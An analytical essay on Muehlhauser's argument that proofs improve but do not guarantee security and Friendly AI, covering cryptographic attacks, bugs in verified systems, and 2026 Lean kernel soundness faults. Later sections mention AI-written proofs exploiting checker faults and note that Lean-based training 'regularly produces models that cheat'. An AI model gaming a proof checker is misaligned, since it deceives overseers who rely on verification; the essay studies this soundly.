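# Luke Muehlhauser's "Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness"

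## The essay's argument and its examples from cryptography

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* is a short essay by Luke Muehlhauser, posted on 3 October 2013 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small Californian non-profit he then directed. MIRI's researchers worked on the theory of what they called Friendly AI, a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good, possibly even as it rewrites its own code. They often talked about proofs, and many people thought they were promising a mathematical guarantee that a machine would behave well. Muehlhauser wrote the essay to correct that reading. He argued that a proof gives people more confidence in a system than they could otherwise have, but not certainty. Most of his examples come from cryptography, where researchers had spent years arguing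 over the phrase "provably secure".

### What a proof about a system involves

Suppose an engineer wants to be sure that a lift's control program never moves the car with the doors open. She first has to turn that wish into a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. It might say that whenever the door sensor reads "open", the motor command is off. Formal verification is proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that the program meets the specification. The proof covers every possible sequence of button presses and sensor readings, which no amount of testing could do.

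The proof also relies on things it doesn't prove, which are called its trusted base. The sensor might stick, the compiler might mistranslate the program, the processor might have a fault, or the software that checked the proof might contain a bug. The specification is also part of the trusted base, and the engineer's describes what she wants poorly, because a lift that never moves would satisfy it, and so would one that plunges down the shaft with its doors shut.

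### Rabin's proof and Rivest's attack

Cryptographers usually prove something of a different kind, and Muehlhauser opens with the earliest case. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, described a public-key system, in which anybody can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. The public key is a large number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. To encrypt a message, the sender writes it as a number, squares it, and keeps the remainder after division by n. (Rabin's function was slightly more general, x(x + b), but inverting it also requires extracting square roots.) Someone who knows p and q can easily find the roots for each prime separately and combine the results. There are normally four roots, and the recipient keeps the one that makes sense as a message.

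Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt such messages can also factor n. Cryptographers now call this kind of proof a security reduction. It turns any method of breaking the system into a method of solving a mathematical problem that people believe is hard.

The argument can be worked by hand with n = 77. Suppose an attacker has a device that decrypts messages. She picks a random number, say 17, and squares it to get 289, which leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 77. She gives the device 58. Four numbers below 77 (17, 38, 39 and 60) have squares that leave this remainder, and the device returns one of them. She subtracts 17 from the answer and computes the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the result and 77.

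| Root returned | Difference from 17 | gcd with 77 | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 77 | nothing |
| 38 | 21 | 7 | 77 = 7 × 11 |
| 39 | 22 | 11 | 77 = 7 × 11 |
| 60 | 43 | 1 | nothing |

This works because 38 and 17 have the same square modulo 77, so 77 divides (38 − 17) × (38 + 17), which is 21 × 55. Neither 21 nor 55 is a multiple of 77, so one is divisible by 7 and the other by 11. The device receives only 58, so its answer can't depend on which of the four square roots the attacker started from. Each try therefore works with probability one half, and the chance that ten tries all fail is about one in a thousand.

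Rabin also showed that a device able to decrypt only one message in a thousand could still be used to factor n. This would take about 2,000 times as long as a single decryption, plus a trivial amount of arithmetic. So as long as factoring large numbers remains impractical, no practical method can decrypt even that small a share of the messages. RSA, the better-known system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had published shortly before, had no such proof, and for all anyone knew it could be broken without factoring.

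Rivest soon noticed that the proof of security also describes an attack, in which Alice, the legitimate owner of the key, takes the place of the hypothetical device. If an attacker persuades Alice to decrypt 58 and send back the answer, and the answer is 38 or 39, the attacker can factor n by the same calculation as in the table and then read everything anyone sends her. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, point out the irony that the same trick does less damage to basic RSA, where one careless decryption reveals one message but not the key. They suggest that Alice might comply if, for example, her system had crashed and the request seemed to come from a customer trying to recover lost data. Several later systems also have proofs tying them to factoring, and according to *Some Remarks on Williams' Public-Key Crypto Functions* (2006), those proofs convert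 into attacks in the same way because they are constructive.

Rabin had partly anticipated this. Signing a message in his scheme also requires extracting a root, and he remarked that an adversary might give the signer messages to sign in the hope of learning the factors. He had the signer add a random suffix and scramble the result before taking the root, so that the adversary could not control the number whose root was taken. He described no such precaution for encryption. Later designers added one by padding each message with random digits before squaring. Alice then returns only the message and keeps the rest of the root secret.

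Rabin's theorem remained true, but his scheme was vulnerable because the theorem assumes an attacker who has only the public key and the ciphertext. A real attacker may also be able to send messages to Alice.

### Three reasons for doubt

Muehlhauser gives three reasons why "provable security" misleads people, especially non-experts. One is that the hardness of the underlying problem is an assumption. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*, observe that an unconditional proof of security for any public-key system would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Muehlhauser concludes that "proof" means something different here from what it means in mathematics, where one can trace a result back to the axioms. This goes a little too far, because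 Rabin's reduction is an ordinary theorem with an ordinary proof. The theorem shows that the system is secure if factoring is hard, and the phrase "provably secure" leaves out that condition.

His next reason is that the formal requirements may leave out something the attacker can do or find out. His leading example is Rivest's attack. Goldreich gives a starker one. Some textbooks once defined a secure cipher as one from which nobody can recover the secret key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends every message unchanged meets that definition.

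Muehlhauser's other named example is Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on a widely used standard for RSA encryption. Koblitz and Menezes explain it with a simplified version. A sender wants to transmit a 128-bit secret key under a 1,024-bit RSA modulus. He puts a random number in front of the key and fills the remaining places on the left with zeros. The receiving computer decrypts the message, looks for the zeros, and sends an error message if they are missing. An attacker who has intercepted the ciphertext sends the computer many altered copies and notes which ones it rejects. RSA allows her to multiply the encrypted number by a factor of her choice without decrypting it. She learns a little about the number's size from each acceptance or rejection, and with enough replies she can work out the number itself.

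This example does not really show a proof missing something, because there was no proof. The Danish cryptographer Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, uses the same attack to argue for proofs. He says that if the standard had come with a reduction to the problem of inverting RSA, such a shortcut could not have existed. Koblitz and Menezes, who are much less enthusiastic about proofs, agree with him, provided that the proof allows for an attacker who can submit ciphertexts of her own choosing. This condition matters because Rabin's scheme had a reduction and was still broken by a chosen-ciphertext attack.

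Security proofs can also miss side channels, the information that leaks from a system's physical operation. A proof normally treats decryption as a mathematical function that takes in one number and returns another. But a chip also takes time, draws power and gives off radiation as it decrypts, and all three can vary with the secret key. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe how a defence against one leak can create another. If a device does extra work for every 1 in the key, measuring its running time or power use may reveal where the 1s are. Engineers can hide this by adding dummy operations for the 0s. But if an attacker causes a fault during a dummy operation, the output doesn't change, which shows her where the 0s are.

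Muehlhauser's last reason is that the proof itself may be wrong. Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues (2007), in *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing*, proposed two schemes by which a chain of signers, such as internet routers, could produce one short joint signature. In the ordered multisignature scheme, everybody signs the same message. In the identity-based scheme, each router signs its own message, and something like its network address serves as its public key. Muehlhauser reports that other researchers broke the first scheme, but Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009), in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, broke the second. The error comes from his source, *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, in which Koblitz and Menezes (2010) confused the two schemes.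 They pointed out the mistake themselves in August of that year.

The mathematics of the break is worth following, since it shows how plain an error can get past the experts. The scheme's security rested on a new problem that Boldyreva and her co-authors had devised for the purpose. Stripped down, it runs like this. U, V and P are known elements of a group, which here means objects that one can add together and multiply by whole numbers, and S is a secret element. A solver may name a number m and gets back three elements:

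X = m·r·U + S, Y = r·V + S, Z = r·P

Here r is a random number, chosen anew each time, that the solver never sees. She must produce a valid triple for some number she has not asked about. According to the paper's Theorem 5.1, which has a four-page proof, this would take an astronomical amount of work for anyone restricted to the basic group operations.

Hwang and colleagues needed two questions and some school algebra. Suppose the solver asks about 2 and 3 and gets back (X₁, Y₁, Z₁) and (X₂, Y₂, Z₂). She then computes −3X₁ + 4X₂, −Y₁ + 2Y₂ and −Z₁ + 2Z₂. In the first two sums the copies of S add up to one S, and in all three the random numbers combine into a new one, 2r₂ − r₁. The result is a valid triple for the number 6, which she has produced without learning S. She can find the weights for other numbers by solving two linear equations. The same method lets anyone with two genuine signatures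 from one signer forge that signer's signature on any message.

People disagreed at first about what had gone wrong. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) blamed the model, which he thought ruled out the operations the attackers used. Adam O'Neill, one of the scheme's four designers, replied under the post that the attack works within the model and that their proof had a bug. The algebra supports him, because it uses only addition and multiplication by whole numbers. Koblitz and Menezes read the faulty argument as assuming that an attacker would only ask questions and wait for two answers to coincide, not solve an equation. So the case illustrates proof error, as Muehlhauser wanted, whichever scheme he named. The reduction from the scheme to the new problem was sound. Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the broken scheme, published a repaired one with a new assumption and a new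 proof, and left the ordered multisignatures in place.

### The quarrel over the phrase

The cryptographers disagreed sharply about the value of proofs, but both sides objected to the phrase "provable security". Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had started the quarrel with their 2004 paper, in which they called the theorem-and-proof style "often of limited relevance" to cryptography and a source of confusing papers. They prefer to speak of security "arguments", because outsiders take the word "proof" to mean certainty. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called their claims "utterly wrong". He argued that attackers do what the designer did not foresee, so the designer's intuition is worth very little, and only clear definitions and rigorous deduction can cover moves that nobody has thought of. He blamed inadequate definitions for the later failures of schemes that had proofs.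 Yet Goldreich also thought the term "provable security" inappropriate because, in his view, a claim of security is either established or a conjecture, and "provable" adds nothing to it.

Damgård sided with Goldreich on the substance. He wrote that designers should build systems with a reduction in mind from the start. An extra ingredient that critics say serves only to make the proof work may block an attack no one has imagined. Koblitz and Menezes partly agree but add that such changes can also make a system more complicated and open new side channels. By 2019 they were calling "provable security" an oxymoron, though they also credited proofs with forcing authors to be precise and with ruling out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest.

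Muehlhauser's essay closely follows Damgård's, which it cites twice, the second time to support the usefulness of proofs. Both write that an efficient attack "would imply an efficient algorithm for solving the underlying computational problem". Damgård gives four reasons why the phrase misleads, and Muehlhauser adopts only two, the unproved assumption and the limits of the model. He omits the point that a reduction can be too inefficient to give much assurance about keys of practical size, and the warning that an assumption tailored to a system may amount to little more than assuming that the system is secure. He instead adds the possibility of errors in proofs, relying on Koblitz and Menezes.

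### From security to Friendliness

The rest of the essay carries the argument from cryptography to safety-critical machines and then to AI. Set out step by step, it goes like this:

1. A proof of security shows at most that a system meets its formal security requirements.
2. Nobody can be 100% certain that those requirements are the right ones.
3. Nobody can be 100% certain that the proof is free of error.
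4. So no system is "provably secure" in the strongest sense.
5. Engineers who call software "provably safe" have usually verified some or all of it against a formal safety specification, and the same two doubts apply to the specification and to the proof.
6. They apply again to a formal specification of Friendliness, and to any proof that an AI meets it, even if researchers solve every open problem they now know of.
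7. So no AI can be "provably Friendly" in the strongest sense either.

The first step is implicit in the text and the others are nearly explicit. A story of Lipton's fits the fifth step well. In the summer of 1976, he heard Gerry Popek present a large project to prove an operating system secure, which Popek expected to finish in about two years. Popek wrote a formula on the blackboard that was meant to express the absence of leaks. Lipton went up and proved on the spot that it held for any program. The formula was a truth of set theory and had nothing to do with security, so the team could have proved it flawlessly and learned nothing about their system.

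The argument is valid, and its conclusion is modest. To fall short of certainty is compatible with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and also with a one-in-two chance, and nothing in the seven steps helps to choose between them. (Muehlhauser's further claim, that a Friendly AI without a proof "definitely won't work", is a separate one and gets no support from them.)

When Muehlhauser generalises from cryptography, he names only two gaps, the specification gap and proof error. He drops his first complaint about cryptography, that the hardness of the underlying problem is only an assumption, without comment. That is understandable, since a proof about a lift or an autopilot does not usually depend on factoring being hard. But such a proof still makes assumptions about how the hardware works and how the surroundings respond, and he does not list these as a third gap. Faulty implementation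 appears only in the side-channel example. The accuracy of a world model, a formal description of how a system's surroundings behave, comes up only in a footnote that distinguishes proofs about an AI's internal structure from proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. Both problems could belong to the specification gap if it includes everything the formal statement leaves out, but the essay does not explicitly say so. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer can write down exactly the right requirement and still be wrong about how the sensor behaves.

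Specifying Friendliness seems to Muehlhauser much harder than specifying security or safety, because it takes a "heavy dose of philosophy" and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". He makes this point in a parenthesis and doesn't develop it, but the cryptographic cases lend it some support. After Rivest's attack, cryptographers could say precisely what the old requirement had left out. Their first formal definitions of secure encryption still assumed an attacker who only listens, but later ones covered chosen-ciphertext attacks. They could make these corrections because everyone agreed that an outsider reading Alice's mail was a failure. People who disagree about what is good for humanity would not always agree that a given outcome was a failure, so they would have a harder time finding out what their specification had missed.

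## Where proved systems have failed and where they have held

We can now test both claims in Muehlhauser's title against experience with proved servers, compilers, cryptographic libraries and a compression program, which people have tried hard to break. Sorting the failures by where the fault lay is useful because a wrong specification, a bug in neighbouring code and an error in the proof need different remedies.

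### Faults in the specification and the model

In the Bluetooth case, the proof was about a protocol that no device used. When two devices, such as a phone and a laptop, are paired, they have to agree on a secret key. Koblitz and Menezes describe a slightly simplified version of one common method. It uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation and can be added together by a fixed rule. Each device picks a secret number, multiplies an agreed point by it and sends the result to the other. Each then multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both arrive at the same point, and its x-coordinate becomes the key.

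An eavesdropper can't work out the key, but an attacker between the devices could replace the points they send. So each device computes a six-digit number from what they have exchanged and displays it, and the owner presses OK if the numbers match. Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure in 2009.

Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke it on every Bluetooth implementation. Real devices computed the six-digit number from the x-coordinates alone, so if an attacker changes only the y-coordinates, setting both to zero, the displays still match and the owner presses OK. The altered points no longer lie on the agreed curve, but the devices multiply them by their secret numbers anyway. Any even multiple of such a point is the "zero" of the addition rule, which many devices store as (0, 0). If both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the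 time, both devices end up with the key 0, which the attacker knows.

Lindell had treated the points as abstract objects without coordinates, so in his version the six-digit number was computed from the entire point. Devices built exactly to that version would have been safe from the same attack, because their displays would have shown different numbers with probability 0.999999. Rabin's theorem had failed by assuming too weak an attacker, but the problem with Lindell's was that it assumed a stronger protocol than the one in people's phones.

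Lindell wrote his proof for human readers. Having a computer check each step removes errors in reasoning, but somebody still has to write the specification. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities that had escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in the part of the Signal messenger that renews keys to protect them against future quantum computers. Another let a counter overflow, so a number meant to be used only once could repeat.

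The other four were in the verified specification and proof code. Three concerned ML-KEM, a method of exchanging keys, and were a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof about converting data into bytes. The last was an incorrect description of multiplication in ML-DSA, a signature scheme. The proofs about a fast version for Intel processors used that false description as an axiom, so they establish nothing about the code.

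Kobeissi posted his first version on 5 February 2026. A week later Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, gave its account in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that libcrux was a young library that Cryspen had only partly verified. Two recent bugs, one of which he had introduced himself, were in unverified parts, and nobody had yet found one in the verified code. Bhargavan was not answering Kobeissi's count of thirteen, which dates from a revision in June. They may also have been counting different things, since Bhargavan wrote about code and Kobeissi's four faults are in specifications and proofs. A program can contain the right constant while its specification contains the wrong one. But a sound proof connecting the two should then fail, so the fault still undermines the assurance even if users never notice it.

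Bhargavan also gave figures for HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of code from verified source, and the compiler added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years they twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which made up little more than one per cent of the total. This is a developer's own tally, not a systematic search, but it covers a long period of heavy use. It fits Kobeissi's finding that most of the vulnerabilities were outside the verified parts. Kobeissi's main complaint is that developers don't make clear to users which parts are verified. Bhargavan largely accepted the need for precision and said Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation.

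### Faults in the code around the proof

The most systematic search for bugs in proved systems covered distributed systems, in which several computers hold copies of the same data so that a service survives if one fails. The computers need a protocol to keep the copies consistent when messages get lost and machines crash. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, simulated faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

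| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Joining layer: network communication | 5 | A server applied a repeated message twice and could overwrite newer data |
| Joining layer: disk operations | 3 | A server erased its old backup before it had saved the new one |
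| Joining layer: resource limits | 3 | A server crashed on a message larger than its buffer |

The joining layer connects the verified code to the operating system. Its bugs came from wrong assumptions about the code's surroundings. For instance, the algorithms behind Chapar assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Nine of the eleven bugs in this layer made servers crash or hang. One arose while a server was running code generated from the verified source. The server ran out of stack memory when another machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

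Most of these bugs don't clearly fit either of Muehlhauser's two gaps. The people who wrote the proofs had usually stated the right goal and reasoned correctly, but they had made wrong assumptions about how the network, disk or memory behaved.

Even experts can disagree about whether a gap in a specification is a bug. A client that sends "add one to the counter" and gets no reply will send the request again, and most users would expect the server to add one only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to remove the protection, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour didn't include that guarantee. They added a comment to the code to say so.

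The verification tools could fail badly too. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build tool read only the first of the resulting messages and reported every program as passing, including programs with plainly false assertions. None of the serious tool bugs were in the parts that reason about proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the project, looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols, and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in everyday use and found twelve protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users. Still, they have a convincing explanation for the difference. Verified code can violate a verified property only if the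 programmer makes a mistake and a matching flaw in the specification or the verifier hides it, whereas in ordinary code the programmer's mistake is enough.

How much this improves a whole system is less clear. The twelve protocol bugs were about two per cent of the 555 in the sample, while management tools and data storage accounted for 390. A proof of the protocol removes faults that are hard to find and can corrupt data, but it would leave most of the bugs in those systems. Engineers would have to prove much more of each system to remove the rest, and Fonseca and colleagues recommend storage and management tools as the next targets.

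AI has made it cheaper to write such proofs and to attack the result. In 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression software, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. (Taken alone, this would also be true of a "compressor" that left its input unchanged, but the agents proved other properties as well.)

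Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, gave the code of lean-zip to Anthropic's Claude and asked it to find faults. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up if it learned that the program was verified. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran 105,823,818 tests with malformed or random input. It found no memory fault in the verified code, but it found that the Lean runtime, the C++ program on which all Lean software depends, could write past the end of a block of memory. It also found that a small archive file whose stated size was enormous would crash lean-zip, though the usual unzip program handles such a file without trouble. The agents had proved nothing about the part of lean-zip that reads archive files.

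Yang and colleagues had seen a similar division in 2011, when they tested eleven C compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, which is partly verified. By Gopinathan's account, none of those were in its verified optimisation passes.

The proofs of correctness deserve only part of the credit for the impressive lean-zip result. The unverified archive reader crashed, but it had no memory fault of its own either. Lean's type system rules out many such faults in any program, even one that nobody has proved correct. The test therefore supports using a strict language at least as much as it supports the theorems about compression.

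### Errors in the proof itself

OCB2 encrypts long messages and lets the recipient detect tampering. It came out in 2004 with a proof of security, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) describes practical attacks that several groups reported in autumn 2018. An attacker could forge messages at will and recover the full text of encrypted messages by interfering with the traffic.

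The error was in how the proof joined two parts. OCB2 uses a component that is secure only if the surrounding scheme keeps to certain restrictions. OCB2 didn't always keep to them, so the theorem about the component, though true, didn't apply. The attacks did not affect the related schemes OCB1 and OCB3. Inoue and colleagues proposed repairs to OCB2 with new proofs, while ISO began removing OCB2 from its standards. As with the identity-based signature scheme of Boldyreva and her co-authors, readers could check the faulty step once somebody pointed to it.

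Such errors are not rare. Koblitz and Menezes list ten well-known security proofs that contain mistakes, all for schemes of practical importance. Seven appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences. By Koblitz and Menezes's dates, the mistakes stood for between two and about eleven years. They blame a publishing culture in which authors rush to meet deadlines and put long proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. A mistake in the proof doesn't always mean the scheme is insecure, because authors can sometimes repair the argument or prove a slightly weaker result. But until then, Koblitz and Menezes argue, users should assume the worst.

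A proof checker should have caught the error in OCB2, since it rejects any use of a theorem whose conditions haven't been established. Koblitz had doubts about this remedy. When researchers announced in 2006 that software had reconstructed a famous security reduction, he compared the software's proof with the original and found that it had only formalised the intuitive argument behind the reduction. Computer checking also makes the result depend on the checker being correct.

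### Errors in the proof checker

A program called the kernel decides whether a Lean proof is valid, however the proof was produced. The worst kind of kernel fault is a soundness fault, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who can exploit such a fault can "prove" anything.

*Lean4Lean*, a paper on building a second checker for Lean, states that nobody reported a soundness fault in Lean's kernel during the release history of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. An earlier version of the paper (2024) warned that ordinary testing rarely finds such faults, because they tend to be errors the developer never thought of.

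In the summer of 2026 people began using much stronger AI models to search for faults. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a soundness fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

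A more serious case followed within days, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if one starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds one when it is odd, one always reaches 1. Lean accepted the invalid disproof because its kernel omitted a check when handling certain complicated data types. On 28 July Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip, reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that this fault could also get past comparator.

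The false proof could also get past a second checker, nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different language, Rust. Nanoda did make the check that the official kernel missed. But according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a week-old version of nanoda accepted the false proof because an unrelated fault made it approve the part that the official kernel never inspected. Someone had already reported that fault, and Bailey's current version no longer had it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

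More faults came to light over the next few weeks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), of 10 August, lists five definite soundness faults, including the two from July. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), of 21 August, adds three that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models, bringing the total to eight in a month. The same release replaced an old arithmetic library whose bugs could also have led the kernel to wrong conclusions.

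The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that the three OpenAI faults needed deliberately constructed input and would not arise in a project that checks only its own ordinary source code. These faults therefore matter less for ordinary mathematics than for proofs whose author may be trying to deceive the checker. Such deception is a more pressing worry when AI systems write the proofs.

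Like verification, independent checkers work because a failure requires two things to go wrong together. If two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. Nanoda, an independent checker, rejected the false proofs based on one of Selsam's three faults and could not be affected by another because it doesn't use the Lean runtime.

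The calculation fails if the checkers' errors are related. The checker described in *Lean4Lean* shared the Collatz fault because that part of its design came from the official kernel. Although Nanoda is a separate program, it accepted the false proof based on Selsam's remaining fault. The one-in-a-million figure also applies only to proofs with accidental mistakes. Even checkers with unrelated faults give little protection against a forger who can search for those faults, because the forger needs only one proof that exploits a fault in each checker, as the Collatz proof did.

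Checking a proof also relies on code outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying tick marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in a basic text-handling function outside the kernel. The security firm had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

In response, the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean, wants to make it routine to check proofs with more than one kernel. By February 2027 it plans to add commands that recheck a project with an alternative kernel or with every kernel it distributes. Others want to prove a checker correct. Kumar's company uses a proved checker called Candle, and the *Lean4Lean* project aims to verify one for Lean. But a proof of a checker has its own trusted base, and *Lean4Lean* had not yet formalised the complicated data types behind the Collatz fault.

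In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether within a year a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max thinks one will, because AI companies use Lean to train their models and such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects more faults and more cheating, but he thinks false proofs are brittle. When someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, for example, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

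The Collatz case favours Thomas so far, since anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it relied on a trick. But it was a weak test, because Kumar had published the proof partly to promote his company, and a forger who wanted to win the bet would try harder to hide the trick. Thomas also admits that he gave little thought to proofs of a subtly wrong statement, which even a perfect checker would accept.

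## Whether Friendly AI needs proofs: the essay and MIRI's research strategy

Muehlhauser sums up MIRI's message about Friendly AI in a two-part slogan, "If we prove it correct, it might work" and "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The record of proved systems fits the first, more cautious part.

He gives no argument for this necessity claim. In the essay on MIRI's website he writes that proofs offer more precision than any other method, and that a self-improving AI would be a "world-critical system". Those are good reasons to want a proof, but they don't show that an AI without one must fail. "Definitely" is also an odd word in an essay about how nobody can be certain. A proof is normally evidence about a design and doesn't change how the design behaves. If a lift controller is correct, it was correct before anyone proved it, and an AI might turn out Friendly through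 good engineering or luck even if nobody had proved anything about it.

Muehlhauser's footnote to the slogan weakens it further. He doesn't expect MIRI to verify a whole AI, or think it would need to. He says early AIs may have several layers, with only the "top" control layer designed so that engineers can prove things about it. On this reading, a Friendly AI needs a proof about the part that makes the decisions, and other methods may be enough for the rest. This claim is easier to defend but still needs an argument, and the best one comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

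### Risks that add up

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites its own code many times. Suppose each rewrite has a small probability p of corrupting the AI's goals, independently of all the others. The chance that the goals survive N rewrites is

(1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 10,000, this comes to about 0.00005, or one chance in 22,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving that many rewrites, the AI would need a risk of about one in 100,000 per rewrite. Yudkowsky sometimes spoke of a billion rewrites, which would require a risk of about one in ten billion. Engineers could not establish such a low rate by testing, because they would have to watch tens of billions of rewrites without seeing a failure.

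The risk of error in a proof does not accumulate in this way. In a mailing-list comment of September 2005, which Muehlhauser later added to his essay, Yudkowsky conceded that a proof isn't certain, since the axioms themselves might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, he argued, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure." So if an AI makes only changes it has proved will preserve its goals, the remaining risk lies in what all the proofs share, such as the specification. The table compares the two kinds of AI for p = 0.001 and q = 0.3, where q is the chance that the specification is wrong.

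| Rewrites | Chance of success without proofs, (1 − q)(1 − p)^N | Chance of success with proofs, 1 − q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.70 |

Here the proofs affect how the system behaves, because the AI uses them to decide which changes to make. Yudkowsky thought the method might be feasible because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment. Engineers already proved chip designs correct by choosing the intermediate steps of the proof themselves and having a machine check them.

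The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the risk stays the same with each rewrite. If each rewrite made the AI a more careful programmer, so that a risk of 0.001 halved every time, the total risk would stay below 0.002 however many times the AI rewrote itself. A later version might also notice the damage and repair it. Yudkowsky addressed this last point in October 2013, when he and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three critics in a conversation whose transcript was published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He said that an AI with a false belief will make bad predictions, and so "reality bites back", but that if a rewrite changed a tenth of its goals, the other nine tenths would give it no reason to think anything had gone wrong. That makes errors in goals hard to repair, though it doesn't show how often they would happen.

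Proofs may not entirely remove the repeated risk either. If the proof checker has a fault like those in Lean's kernel, each new proof could trigger it, and an AI that tries thousands of candidate rewrites until the checker accepts one is especially likely to do so.

So an AI that often rewrites the code behind its goals does need a safeguard whose reliability doesn't fall with use. Proof is the clearest example, but nobody has shown that it is the only one. Yudkowsky put it more carefully in December 2008, when he called provably correct or provably non-catastrophic rewrites "the only way I can see" to make a Friendly AI. That is a much weaker claim than saying that everything else will definitely fail.

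### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to work out how such an AI could trust its own rewrites by studying what they called tiling agents. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, a tiling agent can create a similar or slightly better version of itself, which can then do the same. The first agent needs a way to know that the later ones will keep its goals. If they all reason by logic from the same axioms, Löb's theorem rules out the obvious solution, which is for the first agent to prove that whatever its successors prove will be true. Under the theorem, a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable from these axioms, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. The agent therefore can't endorse its successor's reasoning in general. It could endorse a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation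 would be able to prove less than the one before. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around it in simplified settings, but they left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its own rewrites. Yudkowsky admitted that the model was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description won't give anyone a working chess computer, but anyone who can't produce it must be confused about the game. One reader objected that a self-improving AI could just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own settings, and that research on any single model was unlikely to fit the AI eventually built.

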